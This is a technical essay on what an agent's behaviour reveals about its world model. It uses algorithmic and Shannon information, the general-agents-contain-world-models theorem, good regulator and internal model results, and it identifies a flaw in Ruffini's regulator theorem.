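The choice of computer has much worse consequences when an agent has to act on such a prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward under a prior of this kind. For any computable policy, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. The prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and then gives no reward ever again. AIXI therefore never departs from the policy, and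 never finds out that the rewards would have continued. In the barn, by contrast, the table is given, so the choice of computer affects only the number of bits and not which policy is best.

Choosing a computer therefore means choosing a prior, but universality limits its effect. The counting argument for random barns uses only the number of short programs, which has the same upper limit on every computer. On any computer, fewer than one in a million barns without ties has a best policy with a complexity below 1,980 bits, though which barns these are depends on the computer.

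No universal computer matches the uniform prior for corridors of every length. There is a universal computer on which "always right" takes 2,000 bits for 1,000 rooms, but only because its additive constant is that large. As the corridor gets longer, the complexity on this computer grows only with the logarithm of the number of rooms, while Shannon's value under the uniform prior grows by 2 bits per room. On every universal computer, the complexity of "always right" is therefore lower than Shannon's value once the corridor is long enough.

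### Two mice with the same policy

Suppose two mice live in identical copies of the random barn. The first has memorised the correct door for each room and knows nothing else. The second has memorised the entire table and works out the best door whenever it enters a room. They always choose the same door in each room, so they have the same policy, which shares about 2,000 bits with the barn.

Their programs are very different. A table for this barn contains nearly four million independent probabilities. If these are written in millionths, a typical table has a complexity of about 46 million bits. The second mouse's program shares all of those bits with the barn, while the first mouse's program shares about 2,000.

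A policy is a function from situations to actions, so it describes only behaviour. A program has structure as well: two programs can compute the same function in different ways, and each is a string of bits with its own complexity. Let q be the agent program. Since computing π from q cannot add shared information,

I(T:q) ≥ I(T:π),

up to a constant and the 17 bits for the number of rooms. For this barn, behaviour alone shows that a mouse's program shares at least about 2,000 bits with the table, but the true number could be anything up to 46 million.

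The size of the program sets an upper bound, because a program cannot share more bits with anything than it contains. Suppose a mechanical mouse has 2,100 bits of software and behaves perfectly in a typical random barn. At least about 1,980 of those bits go into the choice of doors. This leaves at most roughly 120 bits, plus or minus the constant, for anything else the software might contain about the barn, so the mouse cannot have a detailed map. If its software were 50 million bits long, the same behaviour would be compatible with a complete map, with a list of doors plus a great deal of junk, or with anything in between.

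In the corridor, behaviour and mechanism can hardly differ in this way. The corridor's table has a short description, so even a mouse that has memorised every transition shares only a few bits with it. File size is misleading here, because a list that repeats the word "right" a thousand times takes up thousands of bits but has a complexity of only about 17 bits plus a constant.

Program length might also help to identify planners. One could write a specific planning program and count the bits needed to turn it into a given agent's program. Very few programs of any given length behave like the planner, so if an agent's program does, and is only slightly longer than the planner, it may be the planner with a few changes. This inference is only a heuristic unless one can show that programs of that length cannot produce the same behaviour in a quite different way.

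### A barn that keeps growing

An observer can learn more about the mechanism by making the world larger. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, points out that success in a single finite world can never rule out a lookup table, because a large enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best behaviour. The post therefore considers a sequence of ever larger worlds, each containing the last. A policy's score in a world is its probability of success summed over all starting states and goals, and the policy counts as robust if this score keeps growing quickly as the world expands.

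Suppose a barn has cheese in room 0, and the builder keeps adding rooms at the far end. In odd-numbered rooms the left door leads one room closer, and in even-numbered rooms the right door does. The wrong door leads back into the same room. A mouse that always goes left reaches the cheese from room 1 but gets stuck in room 2. A mouse with a list of the correct doors for the first 1,000 rooms succeeds from all of those, but from almost none of the rooms added later. A mouse that checks whether the room number is odd or even succeeds from every room, however many the builder adds.

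The post proves a general version of this for agents that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time. The input encodes the goal and everything that has happened so far. A lookup table lists actions for finitely many inputs and has a default action for all the others. Once the world is too large for the list to cover, the table's score grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action. If a policy's score grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action, it is therefore not a lookup table, and it must choose each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs.

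An automaton with finitely many states must revisit some of them on a long enough input, so its diagram contains loops. Since infinitely many inputs lead to each of the two actions, the automaton needs at least two distinct loops, one for each action. For example, if the mouse that tells odd from even reads the room number in binary, it needs only two internal states, one for a last digit of 0 and one for a last digit of 1, and each state has a loop.

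The conclusion covers mechanism as well as behaviour, which no count of bits in a single policy could do, but it is weak. Two loops are enough to read the last digit of a number, and the post acknowledges that this is far from an agent. The theorem also does not apply to the corridor with cheese at the right-hand end. If the builder keeps adding rooms on the left, a mouse that always goes right succeeds from every room, so no policy can do better. The post extends the result to automata with a simple stack memory but leaves open whether a similar result holds for Turing machines, which can run any program.

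## An agent that can pursue many goals

The mouse in the two-room barn wants only cheese, and its policy reveals only which door is better in each room. An observer who could give the mouse other goals could learn much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can use its choices to estimate every transition probability in its world.

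A policy now takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. The world has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

### Reading a probability from a bet

Suppose the observer wants to know p, the probability that the red door in the pantry leads back to the pantry. In the barn from the earlier example, p is 0.7. The observer tells the mouse to try this door ten times, returning to the pantry by any route after each attempt. Before the ten attempts, the mouse has to bet on the result by taking a blue or a red door. If it takes a blue door, it succeeds when at least k of the attempts lead back to the pantry, and if it takes a red door, it succeeds when fewer than k do.

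There is no deadline, so the mouse can always return to the pantry for the next attempt, and its chance of winning depends only on its bet and on p. The probability of at least seven successes is 65%, and of at least eight, 38%. A flawless mouse therefore bets on "at least k" up to k = 7 and on "fewer than k" from k = 8. The largest k for which it bets on "at least k" is the median number of successes, and dividing it by the number of attempts gives the estimate, 7/10.

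The observer needs to see only the first door the mouse takes for each k. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole table, including the entries for doors the mouse never uses when looking for cheese.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate δ. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A mouse with a failure rate of 10% still has to place all ten bets correctly, because the worse option is never close enough to the better one to be acceptable. With a failure rate of 50%, it can choose the worse option at k = 7 and at k = 8, so the estimate may be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

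### The error bound

The theorem measures the length of a goal by its depth d, the number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order. N attempts correspond to a depth of 2N + 1: one for the bet, and two for each attempt, since the agent has to return to the state and then get the required outcome. The estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ) = √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

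To prove this, let k be the last number at which the agent bets high. Since that bet was acceptable, the probability of at least k successes is no less than (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The next bet gives the same lower limit for the probability of at most k successes. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same bound holds for lying t or more below it. So k is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean number of successes, Np. The standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), and dividing by N gives the bound.

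A failure rate of δ therefore weakens the guarantee as much as losing a fraction δ of the attempts. For p = 0.7 and 100 attempts, the error is at most 0.046 for a flawless agent and 0.048 for one with a failure rate of 10%. With a failure rate of 99%, the maximum error is 0.46, but 10,000 attempts reduce it to 0.046. Even an agent that performs far worse than the best possible one must have an accurate model if it maintains that performance on very long goals. But an agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If a door leads to the attic once in a thousand times, a flawless mouse betting on the outcome of 100 attempts always chooses "fewer than one", so the estimated probability is zero.

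The bound is often pessimistic, because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for every possible distribution. For p = 0.7 and 100 attempts, a mouse with a 10% failure rate still has to bet exactly like a flawless one, and the estimate is exactly 0.70. For small δ and large N, Richens and colleagues show that the error is of order δ/√N + 1/N.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned a model of this world from random steps and used it to plan, while the procedure used only the agent's choices. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 with depth 50 and 0.031 with depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155. Longer goals soon stop helping because the remaining error is in the agent's own model. All the agents failed completely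 at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the estimates were still good because the agents did well on average.

These agents had explicit models, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure, not whether agents without such models acquire them. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to testing that by recovering the dynamics from agents that learn only Q-values, which estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The method requires access to the agent's internal values as well as its choices.

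### From accuracy to bits

Suppose the observer initially considers all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the bound confines p to an interval no wider than 1/√(N(1 − δ)). The observer therefore gains at least

½ log N − ½ log 1/(1 − δ)

bits. For a flawless agent this is 5 bits with 1,000 attempts, 5.5 with 2,000 and 6 with 4,000, so each doubling adds half a bit. A failure rate of 50% costs half a bit, however many attempts there are.

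A flawless agent provides about twice as much information. With N attempts, the point at which its bet flips can take N + 1 values, all nearly equally likely, so 1,000 attempts provide about 10 bits and each doubling of N adds one bit. The observer can find this point with about ten offers by halving the remaining range each time. An agent whose failure rate stays fixed above zero provides half a bit per doubling in the long run.

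The two-room barn has four unknown probabilities, so a flawless mouse that accepts bets on 1,000 attempts reveals about 40 bits, while a mouse that only looks for cheese reveals 2. The difference is much greater in larger worlds. The earlier example with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 independent probabilities, and the best policy for a single goal reveals 200 bits about them. Under the same uniform prior, a flawless agent that accepts bets on 1,000 attempts reveals about 190,000 bits. This is slightly less than 5 bits per probability, because the observer already expects each one to be around 1%. Doubling the number of attempts adds about 39,600 bits, or half as many in the long run if the agent has a fixed failure rate.

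This theorem requires a much stronger assumption about the agent. Harwood and colleagues object that its goals feel unnatural, and that the agent has to succeed at a class of goals that amounts to modelling individual transition probabilities.

Having many goals is also not enough if they are all short. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for every goal it has to reach in the next step, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. This is because the actions in each state might all have the same effects, in which case every policy is optimal, whatever those effects are. The agent still provides information by Shannon's measure. In the two-room barn, its choice of doors gives the observer one comparison per room, or 2 bits, which make some values of p more likely than others without ruling any out.

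### Other bets

How quickly the error falls depends on what the agent bets on. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, let it bet on either exactly r successes or exactly r + 1. For a flawless agent the error again falls as 1/N, but a failure rate δ adds a term, δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ), that further attempts do not reduce. The chance of r + 1 successes relative to r is proportional to the odds p/(1 − p), so an agent that can tolerate a 10% difference between its options never has to know the odds to better than about 10%. For p = 1/2 and δ = 0.1 the extra term is 0.031, so the guarantee never exceeds 4 bits.

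*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes's February 2026 extension of the theorem, has the agent bet on either r successes in a row or s failures in a row. If the probability of success is p = 0.7, three successes in a row (34%) are more likely than a single failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are less likely. In long streaks, a small change in p changes the relative chances enormously, so it hardly matters if the agent has a moderate failure rate.

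The table gives the order of the error for each bet, leaving out constants.

| The agent bets on | Flawless agent | Failure rate δ |
|---|---|---|
| At least k successes, or fewer (Richens and colleagues) | 1/N | δ/√N + 1/N |
| Exactly r successes, or exactly r + 1 (Lu and colleagues) | 1/N | δ + 1/N |
| r successes in a row, or s failures in a row (Cifuentes) | (log N)/N | (log N)/N, for δ below 1/2 |

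Streaks look best, but nobody could check by experiment whether an agent meets the assumption. Even the best possible mouse gets 100 successes in a row through the red door only about three times in 10^16 attempts, so an observer will never see whether a given mouse's chance is within 10% of that.

Long goals cause a more general problem. Lu and colleagues prove that if a non-optimal agent chooses its actions using only the goal and the current state, its failure rate cannot stay under any fixed limit below 100% across goals of every length. Such an agent may still do well on the bets, the only goals that the proof of Richens and colleagues requires. Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. Their algorithm needs the true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent has a transition right but cannot discover an unknown probability.

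### Randomised agents and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic agent. If a mouse tosses a coin to choose its bet, it wins half the time whatever p is, and half is always at least 50% of the best possible chance. Its failure rate is therefore no more than 50%, although its bets reveal nothing. For this reason Cifuentes requires δ to be below 1/2. The observer now looks for the point at which "fewer than k" becomes the more probable bet. With L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

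√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

The error still falls as 1/√N, so each doubling of N still adds half a bit in the long run. For p = 0.7, 100 attempts and a failure rate of 10%, the limit rises from 0.048 to 0.074, a loss of about 0.6 bits per probability. As δ approaches 1/2, the limit grows without bound.

The same bound holds if the agent cannot fully see which state it is in, or cannot see at all. Since there is no deadline, even a blind mouse that takes doors at random will eventually make all its attempts, and it needs to know p only to place the bet. This works because the goals refer to the true states, so a mouse can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the mouse can observe, and all rooms looked the same to it, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the barn. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result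 false.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav handle hidden states differently, by assuming that the world can be reset. This lets them probe the agent repeatedly from the same history. They recover a model of the agent's observations, and approximate resets add only a small, bounded error.

### What a decoder adds

The n log m theorem counts bits without giving a way to turn a policy into a table. Richens and colleagues give an explicit decoder, a program D that takes the agent's bets and prints estimates of the probabilities. Such a program provides a lower bound for both measures of information at once, because both obey a rule about processing. For a random world X and the policy Π of a capable agent in it,

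I(X;Π) ≥ I(X;D(Π)),

and for one particular table T and policy π,

I(T:π) ≥ I(T:D(π)) − K(D) − O(1).

The decoder can be specified in a page, plus the numbers of states, actions and attempts, so K(D) is small. In a typical random world with 100 states and four actions, the estimates from a flawless agent have a complexity of about 190,000 bits, and nearly all of those bits must come from the policy.

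The decoder's length matters because a long decoder could itself contain the world model. Researchers who look for world models inside neural networks often train a probe, a second model that translates the network's internal activity into states of the world. Richens and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both. In the algorithmic inequality, a probe that had memorised the table would have a K(D) as large as the information it appeared to extract.

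The decoder can recover a world completely even when the policy and the world's table share few bits. In the corridor of 1,000 rooms, it would recover where every door leads, but the table and the policy share only about 17 bits plus a constant, because the corridor has such a short description.

### Shared bits that nobody can isolate

Conversely, two objects can share many bits without having any particular fact in common, as Péter Gács and János Körner discovered in 1973. They asked how much information two people can extract if one sees only X, the other sees only Y, and both must reach the same result without communicating. This amount, the common information, is never more than the mutual information.

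For the mouse with a cold, the common information equals the mutual information. The location of the cheese and the mouse's choice share 1 bit, the side of the barn, which anyone can read from either of them. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) explains that the common information is zero unless X and Y contain an identical part Q. The mutual information is the entropy of Q plus whatever X and Y still share once Q is known, and nobody can extract that second part from both.

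Suppose a barn has 1,000 rooms with two doors each, and a mouse has a list of the better doors in which each entry independently has a one in ten chance of being wrong. An observer who considers all lists equally likely to be correct gains 0.53 bits per room from the mouse's list, or about 531 bits in total. But any correct list could occur with any list the mouse might have, so a property that always came out the same when read from either list would have to be the same for all lists, and would carry no information. Gács and Körner proved that even if a small chance of disagreement is allowed, the number of common bits per room still approaches zero as the number of rooms grows.

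*Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) describes a similar case for individual objects, using a random line in a plane whose coordinates are n-bit numbers in a finite number system, and a random point on that line. The line takes 2n bits to describe (a slope and an intercept), and so does the point (two coordinates). Once the line is known, the point takes only n more bits, so the two together take 3n bits and share n bits of information. But no string containing those n shared bits can be computed, even approximately, both from the line alone and from the point alone.

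A simpler version of the argument uses labels. Suppose every line has a label that can be determined from any single point on it. Two lines that cross must then have the same label, because they share a point. Parallel lines must also have the same label, because a third line crosses both. All lines therefore have the same label, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Two overlapping pieces of a random string can have the same complexities, 2n bits each and 3n together, and the n bits they share are the overlap. So we cannot tell from the three complexities that determine I(x:y) whether the shared information can be isolated.

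For a flawless agent, the policy itself can serve as the common string, because anyone who has the table can compute the best policy. The decoder for imperfect agents comes close to providing such a string. Someone with the true table can round each probability to a grid at least twice as coarse as the error bound. The decoder's estimate, rounded to the same grid, is then either the same or one step away, and one extra bit per probability is enough to determine which.

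### A secret key

*An Operational Characterization of Mutual Information in Algorithmic Information Theory* (Romashchenko and Zimand, 2018) gives a cryptographic meaning to shared bits, which need not form a common string. Alice has the string x and Bob has y. Both know the complexities of x, of y and of the pair, and they can talk only over a public channel. The longest secret key they can agree on has I(x:y) bits, up to a logarithmic term. Earlier researchers had proved the corresponding result for Shannon's measure.

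In the example of the line and the point, Alice knows the line and announces its slope. Bob knows a point on the line, so he can work out the intercept, which becomes the key. With arithmetic modulo 11, for instance, Alice might have the line y = 3x + 5 and Bob the point (4, 6). She announces the slope, 3, and he calculates 6 − 3 × 4 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. An eavesdropper knows only the slope, which provides no information about the intercept.

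The owner of the barn with 1,000 rooms and the trainer of the error-prone mouse could do the same. The owner has the correct list and publishes about 469 bits of checks on it, just enough for the trainer to find and correct the mouse's mistakes. Both then have the correct list, and about 531 of its 1,000 bits are still secret. Mutual information measures how much the two can agree on in secret after communicating, whereas common information measures how much they can agree on without communicating at all.

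Romashchenko and Zimand show that the conversation in their protocol takes about as many public bits as the smaller of the two conditional complexities, here 469. If the random bits that Alice and Bob use are public, any protocol that always sends a fixed fraction fewer bits produces almost no key for some pairs of strings. An observer who has only the mouse's list cannot carry out this procedure, because it requires someone who already has the correct list.

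### What a record of behaviour identifies

An observer often cannot offer an agent bets and has only a record of what it did and what it observed. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three things that such a record might be used to model:

- An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions, including actions the agent would never take.
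- An agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations, including ones the environment would never produce.
- A joint model predicts the actions and observations that this agent and this environment produce together.

Even an unlimited record of one agent in one environment directly identifies only the joint model. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model determines versions of the other two restricted to the actions and observations that can occur. For instance, a record of the mouse that only looks for cheese contains nothing about the two doors it never takes.

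The restricted model can be much simpler than the full one. In an example from the paper, a hidden switch is either on or off, and the agent sees only a noisy reading of it. One action resets the switch at random, and the other leaves it alone. An agent that keeps leaving the switch alone gathers more and more evidence about the switch's position, so a full environment model needs infinitely many states to track what the readings imply. But the agent in the example always resets the switch after leaving it alone once or twice, so the joint model has only five states. The restricted environment model has six, one of which stands for actions this agent never takes.

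The bets of Richens and colleagues avoid this restriction only with an extra assumption. If we treat the offered goal as one of the agent's observations, a record of its bets belongs to the agent model. The decoder can turn that record into a model of the environment because we assume the agent's failure rate is low. That assumption can be wrong. If a mouse wrongly believes the red door leads to the pantry nine times out of ten, it will bet accordingly, and the decoder will output 0.9. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent only by the standards of its own model, the procedure recovers that model with the same accuracy. An observer cannot tell from the bets alone whether 0.9 is true of the barn or only what the mouse believes, but could probably find out by sending the mouse through the door a few dozen times.

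## A thermostat judged by how simple it makes the temperature record

A thermostat has only one goal, so an observer cannot learn about it by offering it bets. But the observer can compare the temperature records of a heated room and an unheated one. The heated room's record is usually much simpler, and several researchers have tried to infer from this kind of success that a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

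Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, described regulation with three variables. S is the state of the system, such as the weather. R is what the regulator does, such as choosing a heat setting. Z is the outcome, here the room temperature, which depends on S and R. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy H(Z) as low as possible. Suppose the outdoor temperature is 0, 10 or 20 °C with equal probability, and the heater can add 0, 10 or 20 degrees. A thermostat that reads the outdoor temperature can keep the room at 20 °C every day, so H(Z) is zero.

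They proved that the simplest optimal regulator chooses R as a function of S. Suppose that on 10-degree days the thermostat sometimes adds 10 degrees and sometimes adds nothing. One of the two resulting room temperatures is at least as common overall as the other. Always producing that one on such days would make the distribution of Z more uneven and lower its entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. If it mixes actions that lead to the same outcome, it can keep one and drop the rest without changing Z.

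The result is much weaker than the paper's title. A function from weather to heat settings is not what most people mean by a model. The function may even be constant, since a regulator that always chose the same heat setting would qualify if that setting worked in all weather. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby mention equally successful regulators that are not models, but dismiss them as "unnecessarily complex". Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that Conant and Ashby's criterion of low entropy also counts a thermostat as good if it reliably keeps a room at 350 °F.

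A commenter on Harwood's post objects that the theorem does not apply to a real thermostat, because it measures the room temperature, not the weather. Conant and Ashby considered regulators that react to errors, but thought them inferior because the temperature has to change before they can respond. They preferred the example of a cow, which produces more heat as soon as its skin feels cold air, before its blood cools.

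### What an exact thermostat has to contain

Control theory has a stricter result for regulators that react to errors, called the internal model principle. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and a room loses 50 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. Holding the room at 20 °C then takes 1,000 watts. A thermostat that supplies 500 watts for each degree below a 20 °C target settles at 18.2 °C, where the heat it supplies equals the heat the room loses. Doubling the response to 1,000 watts per degree raises this to 19.0 °C. No finite response reaches the target, because this thermostat would supply no heat at 20 °C.

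An integrator solves the problem. It adds up past errors, and the thermostat supplies heat in proportion to the total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at exactly 20 °C. The total then corresponds to 1,000 watts. If the weather turns colder and stays that way, the total grows until the heat supplied matches the new loss. Chen (2015), in *Internal Model Principle and Repetitive Control*, calculates that when a controller combines an integrator with other terms, the error caused by any constant disturbance decays to zero.

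The integrator is the internal model. When the error is zero, its output stays constant, like the disturbance it cancels. To cancel a regular daily swing in temperature exactly, the thermostat would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. Wonham (2018) generalises this in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. He assumes that the controller receives outside input only when there is an error, so it runs on its own while regulation is perfect. He also assumes that someone watching only the controller's states could work out the state of the outside world. Under perfect regulation, the controller's states must then match the outside world's states one to one and change in step with them.

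These are strong assumptions. A reader of Harwood's explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, complained that they amount to assuming the conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, but replied that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy them. Some extra condition is needed. *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2002) shows this with a system whose output is zero whatever its input, which regulates perfectly but contains no model of anything. Sontag excludes such systems by requiring the output to reflect sudden changes in the input. Francis and Wonham, who proved the best-known version of the principle in the 1970s, instead required the controller to succeed even if the rest of the system changes.

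The principle does not apply to an ordinary on/off thermostat, because its regulation is never exact. The thermostat lets the temperature drift down, switches the heater on, lets the temperature drift up and switches the heater off.

### The record with the thermostat on and off

Ruffini looked for a result that would also cover this thermostat. His world W and regulator R, both deterministic programs, exchange signals for N steps, and the world prints a record x. For comparison, the same world also runs with an idle regulator that sends only zeros, and prints a record y. The gap is

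Δ = K(y) − K(x),

where every program receives N as free input. A regulator is good if Δ is positive.

Suppose the record contains 10,000 temperature readings. With the thermostat off, the temperature follows the weather, and the shortest description of the record might take 30,000 bits. With it on, the readings move up and down between two limits, and 5,000 bits might be enough. The gap is then 25,000 bits. Since the world is deterministic, its program has to contain the weather, so irregular weather makes the program long.

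Ruffini then asks which pairs of programs could have produced the record. He gives a program of length L the prior weight 2^−L, so that shorter programs are more probable, and updates on x. His theorem limits the posterior weight of any particular pair:

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(I(W:R) − Δ),

where the constant C depends only on the choice of computer. The proof has four steps.

1. The shortest program for the pair has K(W,R) bits, and a fixed routine can run the two together to print x. The pair's prior weight is therefore 2^−K(W,R), up to a constant factor. Updating divides this by the total weight of all programs that print x. That total is at least 2^−K(x), because it includes the shortest program for x. The posterior weight is thus at most 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)), up to a constant factor.
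2. By the definition of mutual information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R).
3. Anyone who has W can run it with the idle regulator and print y, so K(W) is at least K(y), up to a constant.
4. Substituting both into the exponent gives at most K(x) − K(y) − K(R) + I(W:R), which is I(W:R) − Δ − K(R). Since K(R) is not negative, leaving it out keeps the inequality true.

The thermostat has a gap of 25,000 bits, so a world and a regulator that share 100 bits have a posterior weight of at most 2^−24,900, up to the constant.

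This does not show that the two share far more than 100 bits, because the fourth step drops an important term, K(R). Two programs cannot share more bits than the shorter one contains, so I(W:R) is at most K(R), up to a constant. If K(R) stays in the exponent, it cancels whatever the shared information adds. Every pair with a gap of Δ therefore has a posterior weight of at most about 2^−Δ, no matter how much the two programs share. Ruffini's theorem is true, but its bound is looser for pairs that share more only because it omits K(R). If K(W) and K(R) are fixed, though, each extra shared bit does double a pair's weight.

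### Adding up the pairs

Ruffini draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that low shared information becomes exponentially unlikely:

Pr[I(W:R) ≤ Δ − k | x, K(y)] ≤ C′ · 2^−k.

A limit on the weight of each pair does little to limit their total weight if there are enough pairs. So the limit doesn't show that a thermostat with a gap of 25,000 bits almost certainly shares close to 25,000 bits with its world.

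Suppose a world contains a string z of b random bits. The world prints b zeros if the first signal it receives is 1, and otherwise prints z. The regulator always sends 1. With the regulator off, the record is z, which has a complexity of about b bits. With it on, the record is b zeros, which has constant complexity because the length is known. The gap is therefore about b bits. But "always send 1" is a very short program, so the regulator shares almost no information with the world.

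Take b = 1,000, and suppose that everything about this pair apart from z takes 50 bits to describe. The pair then has a prior weight of about 2^−1050. Seeing the row of zeros cannot lower this weight, since updating divides it by a number no greater than 1. A weight this small is consistent with the theorem. But there are 2^1000 possible strings z, nearly all of about the same complexity, and their pairs together weigh at least about 2^−50. The stronger conclusion would limit the total weight of all pairs that share 50 bits or fewer to about 2^−950. As z gets longer, this limit shrinks towards zero while the actual total stays near 2^−50, so no constant C′ can make the conclusion true.

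We can compare the switch with a lock, in which the world adds its string z to the incoming signal digit by digit, modulo 2, and the regulator sends z. The record is again all zeros, but now the world and the regulator share about b bits. There are also about 2^b such pairs, each with a weight of about 2^−b times a constant, so their total weight does not depend on b either. Learning that the gap is a million bits rather than a thousand therefore gives an observer no more reason to prefer the lock to the switch.

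An appendix to the paper contains the same mistake in a simpler form. Ruffini argues there that programs k bits longer than the shortest program for x have a total posterior weight of order 2^−k. Each such program has about that weight, but by his own count there can be up to about 2^k of them, so his argument only bounds their total weight by a constant.

Ruffini recognises that a record can become simple even when the world and regulator share nothing, and gives a world with a switch as an example, but he treats such cases as rare. He is right about worlds that combine z with the signal digit by digit. Each z then needs a different signal, so a random signal simplifies the record by Δ bits with a probability of at most 2^(1−Δ). This reasoning doesn't apply to the world with a switch, because one signal works there for every z.

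An ordinary thermostat is a counterexample too. Its rule, to switch the heater on below one temperature and off above another, might take a few hundred bits to describe, so the thermostat cannot share more than that with the world. Yet the gap keeps growing as the record gets longer, and reaches 25,000 bits after 10,000 readings. The thermostat can remove so much irregularity because it measures the temperature as it goes along, so its program does not have to contain the measurements beforehand.

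Ruffini's October 2025 preprint and the February 2026 journal version both contain the stronger conclusion. As of 30 May 2026, the journal's page showed no correction.

### Why the baseline matters

The switch produces a large gap only because the idle regulator happens to send zeros. If it sent ones, the record would be the same with the regulator on or off, and Δ would be zero, although nothing about the world or the regulator would have changed.

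A better baseline would be the best regulator whose program shares almost no information with the world, much like the best blind controller in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. "Always send 1" is such a regulator, so the switch would no longer produce a gap. The on/off thermostat would hardly produce one either, since its short rule works in almost any weather. To produce a gap, a regulator would have to do better than these general rules, for example by having next week's weather stored in its program and heating the room before a cold front arrives.

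Even with this baseline, the gap would not count shared bits. As with the password-protected safe, a regulator that contains a short password could still remove a million bits of complexity. The earlier single-run inequality avoids both problems because it subtracts the logarithm of the number of starting states that the action merges. If we treat z as the starting state, the signal 1 merges all 2^b possible strings into one output, so the inequality subtracts b bits and guarantees no shared information.

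### Does a single episode need a prior?

Ruffini argues that only algorithmic information theory can deal with a single episode, because nobody has specified a distribution from which the world, the regulator and the record came. The theory also has a standard prior over programs, the weights 2^−L, which has no counterpart in Shannon's theory.

It is true that Δ and I(W:R) need no probabilities. But the theorem is about posterior weights, which require a prior, and the universal prior is still a prior, with the dependence on the choice of computer that Neth criticises. Once we accept a prior over pairs of programs, W and R are random variables and we can use Shannon's measure as well. Under the universal prior, the pair has a weight of about 2^−K(W,R), while the world alone has about 2^−K(W) and the regulator alone about 2^−K(R). We can compare the weight of the pair with the weight it would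 have if world and regulator were independent:

log [ 2^−K(W,R) / (2^−K(W) · 2^−K(R)) ] = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R) = I(W:R),

up to a constant. Shannon's mutual information is the average of this kind of logarithm over all pairs. Algorithmic mutual information is thus the contribution of one particular pair, calculated with the universal prior. The average over all pairs of programs is infinite, because long programs that share many bits contribute too much, but it becomes finite if we set a maximum length.

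Some conclusions about a single episode really do need no prior. Since W and R together determine x, the complexity of x is at most K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R), up to a constant. This puts an upper limit on the shared information, not a lower one. Ruffini derives a lower limit for worlds in which anyone who has W and x can work out R. In that case K(R|W) cannot exceed K(x), apart from the usual slack, and so

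I(W:R) ≥ K(R) − K(x).

This covers the lock, because the record and the string z together reveal the signal. It gives nothing for "always send 1", because K(R) is itself only a constant. It does not apply to most thermostats, because many different programs would have switched the heater on at the same times, even if someone who knows the weather and the room temperature may work out when those times were.

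### Measuring the gap with a compressor

Since no program can compute K, Ruffini suggests compressing both records with the same lossless compressor, such as gzip, and using the difference between the compressed lengths to estimate Δ. Each length is only an upper bound on K, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

For example, suppose the unheated room is a simulation whose weather comes from a pseudorandom number generator. The whole record then has a short description, the simulation program plus the generator's starting value, but gzip will not detect it. The estimated gap may be tens of thousands of bits when the true gap is at most a few thousand. The estimate can also be too small, if the regulator makes the temperature follow a simple rule that the compressor misses.

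The result also depends on the sensor's resolution. If readings are independent and follow a bell curve, and the resolution is fine enough, halving the standard deviation saves one bit per reading. A thermostat that reduces it from 4 degrees to a quarter of a degree would save 4 bits per reading, or 40,000 bits over 10,000 readings. At a resolution of whole degrees, the heated room's record might be mostly one repeated number. At thousandths of a degree, sensor noise might take up most of both files. Ruffini therefore asks researchers to fix the resolution before compressing anything, and to report it.

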